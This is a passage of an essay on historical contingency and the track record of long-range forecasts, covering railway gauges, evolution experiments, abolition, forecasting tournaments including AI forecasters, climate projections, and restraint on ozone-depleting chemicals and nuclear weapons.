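- Second degree: something else would have been better, but people could not have known this in time, or switching would cost more than it was worth.
- Third degree: people could have had something better at a worthwhile cost, but they did not get it.

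They consider only the third degree a market failure, and doubt that anyone has found a real example. They argue that if people can see that B will be better in the long run, its owner can sell it cheaply at first and profit later. Laboratory evidence gives them some support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose participants never got stuck with the inferior of two products.

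Second-degree path dependence matters more to people who want to steer the long-run future, because many of those cases result from a lack of foresight. Puffert's best example is the width of railway tracks. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked on a mining tramway of that width. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half the world's railways now use Stephenson's width, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one. Nobody building a local line in the 1830s could have foreseen a continental network. Spain chose a different width, and converting its tracks would have cost about $5 billion.

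Even when people understand a problem, they can fail to fix it because they don't coordinate. British railways used small, outdated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But collieries owned thousands of the old ones, and the railways would have saved little until most owners switched. The wagons disappeared after the state took over the railways and the coal industry.

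### Running history again

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which the same songs competed for popularity several times from the same starting point, a test nobody can run on railways. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website popular with teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the titles. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", all starting with no downloads, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

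Seeing other people's choices made the popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. One song ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best by the independent ranking had only about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

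The effect was stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity. The amount of contingency therefore depended partly on a design decision. But choosing a free song is easy and has no serious consequences, and the experiment ended within a few months, so we cannot infer from it whether eight copies of medieval Europe would have ended up with different religions.

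In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and fed them a little glucose each day. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. All twelve populations evolved larger cells and faster growth on glucose. After about 31,500 generations, the bacteria in one population began to eat citrate and increased greatly in number. No other population had evolved this ability when Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported the result in 2008.

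The researchers had frozen samples, so they could restart evolution from different points. Bacteria from the first 15,000 generations never evolved the ability again in tests of about nine trillion cells, but some from generation 20,000 onwards did. An earlier mutation, of no obvious importance at the time, had apparently made the later change possible.

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the history of life from an early point, it would almost certainly not produce anything like humans. But Simon Conway Morris, who had studied many of the same fossils, thought that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable. He emphasised convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently.

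Lenski's bacteria give each of them some support, because every population got better at growing on glucose but only one evolved the ability to eat citrate. Later work makes that innovation look less exceptional. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* under conditions that rewarded eating citrate more directly, and got 46 separate citrate-eating strains, some within 12 generations. The environment can therefore affect whether a change depends on rare accidents or happens almost routinely.

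### Inventions, farms and states

Human history contains some repeated trials of its own. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups of researchers also independently came up with the generalised urn behind Arthur's model, in the early 1980s or just before.

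These cases show that many discoveries did not depend on one person, but not that every discovery was inevitable, because Ogburn and Thomas listed only those made more than once. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later compared researchers to blindfolded people picking apples. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, two or more people will reach for the same apple in about 264 cases, and about 368 apples will be missed. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be common even if people miss more than a third of what they could have found. They may find the rest later, so this is a stronger argument about the timing of discoveries than about what people eventually discover.

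Farming is a better test because the people who developed it were so far apart. Archaeologists recognise about eleven regions where people probably began to farm independently, including the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea. All of these cases followed the end of the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable, so they were not completely independent. But the farmers of Mexico could not have got the idea from those of China. Our species had lived for some 300,000 years without farming, and then took it up in many places within a few thousand years.

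States also developed in parallel. When Spanish soldiers reached the Aztec capital in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been almost entirely separate from those of Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Spaniards found a large city with markets, taxes, nobles, priests and slaves, much of it familiar to them.

In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues used data on 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years to test for such similarities. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. A single underlying dimension accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among societies. If the nine measures had been unrelated, the strongest dimension would have accounted for little more than a ninth. Large societies tended to have elaborate governments, writing and money wherever they were.

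This is good evidence that societies had only a few ways to become large. But several of the measures partly measure size, so we would expect some agreement among them anyway. The data also do not show that any particular society had to grow, and many did not. And the nine measures leave out much of what people care about in the long-run future. Two equally complex societies could differ in their laws on slavery, the gods they worship and whether women can rule.

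### How long institutions and shocks have lasted

People who write a constitution usually intend it to last, so how long constitutions survive is a fair test of deliberate design. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that half fail within 19 years and only 19 percent last 50 years.

If constitutions faced a constant yearly risk of failure that removed half of them in 19 years, 16 percent would be left after 50, which is close to the real figure. At that rate, a constitution would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of reaching the present age of the American one. The risk is evidently much lower in some countries than in others. Design explains part of the difference. The three researchers found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, go into more detail and involve more of society in their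 making. However, the end of a constitution may change little. The Dominican Republic has had more than thirty, many very similar to the one before.

Some physical shocks have also faded quickly. Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War typically returned to their previous rank by size within about 15 years. The cities still had the advantages of their locations, such as a good harbour or a central position.

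The effects of other shocks seem to have lasted for centuries. Nathan Nunn combined shipping records with documents on the origins of enslaved people to estimate how many people each of 52 African countries lost to the slave trade between 1400 and 1900. In his 2008 study, the countries that lost the most people for their size were the poorest in 2000. They had not been the poorest to begin with, since slave traders had often gone to the more densely populated areas. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon later found that people whose ancestors had suffered most from the trade trusted their relatives, neighbours and governments less.

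Morgan Kelly doubts much of this kind of research because neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. If Nunn's 52 countries fell into groups of four that were alike in every relevant respect, he would have only 13 independent observations. The true standard error would be twice as large as it seemed, so a result that appeared to be three standard errors from zero would be only one and a half.

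In 2019 Kelly examined 27 studies that linked present conditions to the distant past. He replaced the historical variable with artificial data that was meaningless except that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the artificial data commonly explained the present better than the real history did. The statistics in this literature are therefore much weaker evidence than they look. The slave trade could still have had lasting effects, and Nunn's argument also draws on historical accounts of how raiding destroyed trust and government.

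### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

Slavery existed in most large farming societies, on both sides of the Atlantic, long before Columbus. Almost every country outlawed it within a period of about two centuries. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was far from inevitable. He thinks that if a particular campaign in Britain had failed, slavery might have remained widespread and legal even in a world with modern technology.

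His main evidence is that abolition went against powerful economic interests. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, when its sugar colonies were still profitable. When it freed most of the enslaved people in its empire in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending. It also used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to end their slave trades. Most later abolitions were therefore influenced by Britain's, whereas farming began independently in several places. Slavery is also not obviously incompatible with industry, since Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in its factories and mines.

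Historians have disagreed for decades about how much history has depended on accidents and decisions. One example is British abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies were declining and industrial capitalism no longer needed them. If he was right, abolition would probably have come without the campaigners. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, and that public pressure brought about abolition. About 400,000 people had signed petitions against the trade in 1792.

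Christopher Leslie Brown, on whom MacAskill relies heavily, gives contingency a larger role. Many people in Britain had long disliked slavery without acting against it. Brown argues that a movement formed in the 1780s largely because defeat in the American Revolution made the British anxious about their moral reputation. Without that war, or with a different result, the campaign might have started much later or taken another form.

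Other historians object to putting British campaigners at the centre. Manisha Sinha emphasises the resistance of enslaved people. In the colony that became Haiti, they rose up in 1791 and ended slavery by force, years before Britain banned the slave trade. Resistance like this happened wherever there was slavery, so it would have pressured slave owners in almost any version of history. But enslaved people also rebelled in ancient Rome, where slavery survived.

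The evidence for contingency is strongest for the timing of abolition. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848, so politics alone could change the date by half a century. Brazil kept slavery until 1888. It is much harder to say whether slavery would still be legal in 2026 without the British campaign, because there is no separate industrial civilisation to compare with ours. MacAskill has shown that the usual economic explanation is inadequate, but another cause, such as the spread of literacy or representative government, could still have led to abolition.

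### Which features have been contingent, and for how long

Over thousands of years, technology and the scale of society have been the features of history that depended least on accidents and decisions. Separate peoples repeatedly developed farming, cities and states. But the timing of these changes varied a great deal and had permanent consequences. Farming and states generally developed earlier in Europe and Asia than in the Americas, which is one reason the Spaniards reached Mexico before the Aztecs could reach Spain.

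Accidents and decisions have strongly shaped conventions, such as the width of a railway track, for as long as two centuries. Conventions last because everyone gains from doing the same thing, and usually because no alternative is much better. These conditions also limit how much the choice of convention matters. Constitutions and borders depend heavily on wars and decisions, but most of their effects have lasted for decades rather than centuries.

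Values and religions are the parts of history most likely to have been contingent, lasting and important. Christianity and Islam each began with a small group of people in one place, and now have more than four billion followers between them. It is hard to believe that their scriptures and holy days would be the same if events in the first or seventh century had gone differently. It is less clear whether people would also have had very different views about family, property or the treatment of strangers, and the best evidence on such questions comes from disputed single cases like abolition.

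Few of these lasting effects were deliberate. Stephenson, for example, wanted a working railway between two English cities. The abolitionists are the clearest exception, because they foresaw a world without slavery, wanted it, and helped to bring it about. Like the officials who fought smallpox, they did not need to foresee what later centuries would be like.

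## How far ahead forecasts have been accurate

Researchers can measure how accurate forecasts are by collecting them and comparing them with what happened. They have checked many thousands of forecasts of events months ahead, but few of events 25 years ahead and almost none beyond that.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a forecaster gives a coup a 20 percent chance and it happens, that alone does not show that the forecast was bad, so researchers look at many forecasts together. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 20 percent likely happen about 20 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they use.

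The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the average of (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

Suppose coups happen in two countries out of ten. Anna gives every country a 20 percent chance, so her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²)/10, or 0.16. Ben gives 50 percent to four countries, including the two that have coups, and 0 percent to the other six, so his score is (4 × 0.5²)/10, or 0.10. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben gets the better, lower score because he also knew something about which countries were in danger. Anna used only the base rate, meaning how common coups are, and a forecaster who cannot beat the base rate has told us nothing about individual cases.

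### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported on about 28,000 of their predictions. Most concerned outcomes one to five years ahead, such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

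In Tetlock's 2005 study, specialists did hardly any better than well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. People who explained most events with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, and in *Superforecasting* (2015) Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that it had declined towards chance by about five years. Newspapers often reported that the experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) call this an exaggeration and point out that the 2005 study had no data on whether forecasts beyond five years were futile.

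Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments with about 500 questions on world events, most of which had answers within a year. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. Selection, training and teamwork can therefore extend foresight, but the tournaments showed this only for periods of months.

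### Political forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer-range forecasts, which he could check in 2022. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues picked these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. They left out countries such as Iceland because anyone could have been right about them.

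The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The base-rate column shows the score from giving every case a probability equal to the frequency at which the events occurred. This is a demanding standard because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
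| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons were still much more accurate than the base rate after 25 years. They had given an average chance of 72 percent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to those that did not. Specialists did no better than non-specialists at forecasting border changes, and after 25 years both groups were only slightly more accurate than the base rate. If their errors kept growing along the curve that best fits the data, then soon after the 50-year mark their border forecasts would be no better than always saying 50 percent.

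The success on nuclear weapons depends on only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Many forecasters were right about them, but perhaps for the same few reasons, so their forecasts are much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and might have done better with more time.

Their ranking also depended on luck. In 1997, specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average chance of 5 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in war within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war in those years, the specialists' combined score for their 10-year and 25-year forecasts would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. The Brier score also penalizes such mistakes fairly lightly. If a war happens,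 a 1 percent forecast scores 0.98 and a 10 percent forecast scores 0.81. A logarithmic score, −ln(f), separates them more sharply, at 4.6 against 2.3, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes.

Forecasters are also prone to underestimate how risk accumulates over long periods. A steady risk of 10 percent every five years compounds to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a steady risk implies.

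### Why the climate is easier to foresee

Climate scientists have done much better over similar periods. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 onwards with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little. Several of the 17 date from the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades.

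A climate projection can be wrong because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other pollutants cause the Earth to retain. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

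James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. But he assumed forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did, largely because he expected more methane and halocarbons. Correcting for that reduces the overestimate to about 21 percent (1.54 divided by 1.27), which is within the margin of error. Part of his error came from successful collective action, because countries agreed to phase out many halocarbons to protect the ozone layer.

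Some of the early projections were right partly by luck. They left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made the modelled climate too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. The later models include ocean heat uptake and the other gases, so their projections are better evidence that scientists understand the climate.

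Climate is easier to forecast than war, partly because the physics of the atmosphere will be the same in 2100 as it was in 1970. Averaging over the whole planet and several decades also smooths out the weather, just as the shape of Wells's heap of sand does not depend on any one grain. Most importantly, the atmosphere does not react to forecasts, whereas a government that reads a forecast of war may prevent the war. Inventions are even harder to foresee, as Popper argued.

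Some facts about societies are nearly as predictable as the climate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3 percent too high. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born, so the forecasters had to estimate only deaths and two decades of births.

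### *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by Donella Meadows and her colleagues, used a computer model of physical limits and human behaviour called World3 to simulate how population, industry, food, resources and pollution would affect one another up to 2100. In its standard run, growth continued until population and output collapsed during the twenty-first century. In other runs, better technology or deliberate limits on growth prevented the collapse. Meadows and her colleagues described the runs as tendencies rather than exact predictions.

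Graham Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported in 2008 that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with newer data and a later version of the model, and two runs fitted best. In one, natural resources are twice as plentiful as in the standard run, but pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technological progress softens the decline. The run with a deliberately stabilised world fitted worst.

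These comparisons are a weak test of the book's main warning. The two best-fitting runs follow similar paths until about now and separate later, so we cannot yet tell from the data whether a collapse will follow. Anyone extending the trends of 1970 would also have expected decades of growth, so the warning should be judged mainly on whether the downturn comes on time.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

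In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a forecasting tournament on dangers to humanity. From June to October, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for accuracy and good arguments. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that by 2100 a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster put those chances at 9 percent and 1 percent.

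*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion. The experts knew more about the dangers and the superforecasters had better records on short-range questions, but the discussion did not settle which advantage mattered more.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds the most. They expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point. They agreed much more about the chance that AI would do humanity severe and lasting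 harm within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. Their agreement about the next thousand years is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate, and nobody now alive will be able to check them.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its original existential risk tournament, all of them short-range. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

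The results also didn't show which side was more likely to be right, because people who had been more accurate on the short questions were neither more nor less worried about 2100. A forecaster who gives extinction no chance can never lose points for it, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters and experts in the tournament both badly underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems later achieved, and experts gave 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

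The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both green technology and AI, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI.

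The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them. That makes the jump less dramatic, but the forecast was still far too low.

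The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. People who change their forecasts this much within a year are unlikely to have a firm view of where AI will be thirty years from now.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts. Developers usually take a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and add a program that guides it through a long research process. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a system that estimated a 7 percent chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system estimated 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 percent.

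The best AI forecasting systems are now about as good as the best people on short-range questions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and possible wars, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Metaculus, the website that runs the contest, also scores AI systems and people on a common scale. Extending the trend in those scores to July put the best systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the site's professional forecasters. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup. In September the Hindustan Times reported that an AI had won one of these seasonal contests for the first time.

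Winning one contest of this size is partly luck, and start-ups' claims of large profits from their forecasts are hard to verify. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects to headlines about a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters, and recommends combining AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest too.

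The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would never forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, because they think people are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. If they are right, AI will make good forecasts cheaper but won't make forecasts accurate much further ahead. If AI systems become much more accurate than people over the next few years, the limit was at least partly due to human ability. Either way, the contests test forecasts over weeks or months. The three forecasts about colds agree closely, but nobody will know until 2040 whether they are accurate.

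### Forecasting what each choice would do

Few long-range forecasts have been scored, partly because the forecasters never meant them to be. Open Philanthropy found that old forecasts were often too vague to judge, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. Even Tetlock's most ambitious question, on the chance of nuclear war within a hundred years, will not have a final answer until 2097.

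Steering the future requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. These are even harder to score, because people can take only one option and can never check the forecasts for the others. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI greatly sped up AI research (METR 2025). If that never happens, their answers can't be scored.

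Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose relations between two powers are equally likely to be good or bad. They sign a treaty 80 percent of the time if relations are good and 20 percent of the time if they are bad. With or without a treaty, the risk of war is 10 percent if relations are good and 50 percent if they are bad. War then follows in 18 percent of the cases with a treaty (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50) and 42 percent of those without one. A forecaster who gave these figures would earn an excellent score, but a government that signed the treaty because of them would not reduce its risk of war.

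Steering the long-run future requires forecasts of what would follow from different courses of action, and climate projections come closest to providing them. In 1988, Hansen published projections for high, middling and low emissions. Scientists could later test the physics behind them using actual emissions. Nobody has a tested model of this kind for what would follow from a world government, a ban on a technology or a century of reflection.

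## When states have given up or limited a technology

States have sometimes banned or limited a technology because they foresaw harm from it. These cases show whether countries without a common government can act together on such a forecast. Barnett and colleagues, who think full automation is inevitable, believe such restraint works only when people give up little.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

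In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free their chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the theory and found other uses for the gases. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent in a decade, leaving a hole that nobody had predicted there.

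In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Stronger evidence followed within months, and governments soon agreed to phase CFCs out entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

Agreement to limit CFCs was easier because a few companies made most of the world's supply. DuPont, the largest, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Some users turned out not to need a substitute chemical. Electronics firms, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make them in ways that needed no cleaning.

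By its own estimates, the United States also had a strong reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did, so it did not face a collective action problem. In the late 1980s, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in and about $1.4 trillion if none did.

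Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, because many were just beginning to buy refrigerators that used those chemicals. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional cost of switching to substitutes. Members also agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so refusing to join meant losing suppliers and customers. China and India joined soon after rich countries agreed to create the fund, and the treaty now has 198 parties.

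Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Countries claimed to produce almost none, yet annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Instruments in South Korea and Japan recorded spikes in the gas when the wind blew from eastern China, and researchers traced about half the increase to that region, mostly to two provinces. Campaigners found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

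China then cracked down. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the latest full edition of a report that hundreds of scientists prepare for the treaty's members, found that emissions had fallen substantially. Gaps in monitoring, however, made it impossible to tell whether all the illegal production had stopped. Early detection kept the damage small. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* simulated a bad case in which most of the illegal gas was still trapped in foam and would leak out later. Even that would delay the hole's recovery by only about two years.

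According to the Montreal Protocol's Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. In a 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues, uncontrolled growth in these chemicals destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

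The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery because the weather over Antarctica varies so much. The UN's weather agency ranked the 2025 hole among the mildest in over two decades (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979, and the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds.

An exemption in the treaty may matter more. Factories can still use the chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical figure at 3.6 percent and estimate that leaks at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026)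 reports that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024.

The main substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), do almost no harm to ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to cut them too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Funding is now harder to secure. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated poorer countries would need at least $1.23 billion from the fund for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. They also failed to agree on new monitoring stations, although the CFC-11 episode had shown how useful they are.

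### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had about nine. American officials foresaw that others would soon build them. A government committee concluded that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race, because the same uranium and much of the same equipment could be used for power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international agency should own the mines and run the dangerous plants. If a country seized a plant on its territory, the others would have a clear warning.

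Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls later. Each would have had to trust the other between the two steps, which is the commitment problem that Fearon later described. In December a UN commission approved the plan 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

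Stalin might have refused any version of the plan, since he had already ordered a rapid programme to build a bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949. The plan is still remarkable as an attempt at steering, because a government with a monopoly on the most powerful technology of its time proposed placing it under a world authority.

States later settled for trying to limit how many countries had the bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised the five existing nuclear powers and obliged its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, and there are nine nuclear powers today.

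About thirty states have at some time considered or worked on nuclear weapons, and most of them held back or gave up. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason for this restraint. West Germany and Japan had American protection, a partial substitute for their own weapons, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes.

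Giving up weapons can also look like a mistake afterwards. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads. It never had full control of them and sent them to Russia in return for promises to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They missed a large secret programme in Iraq that was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries then accepted more intrusive checks. Inspectors also need access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

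The existing nuclear powers meanwhile built far more weapons than people had imagined in 1946. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and fell by over 80 percent, to about 12,000, by 2025. Most of the drop followed the end of the Cold War, when the rivals had less reason to compete, but treaties made the cuts easier to trust. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

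Inspections under New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The two countries own nearly 90 percent of all nuclear weapons and now have no binding limit on them. China, which never accepted such limits, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding about 100 a year.

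### Biological weapons

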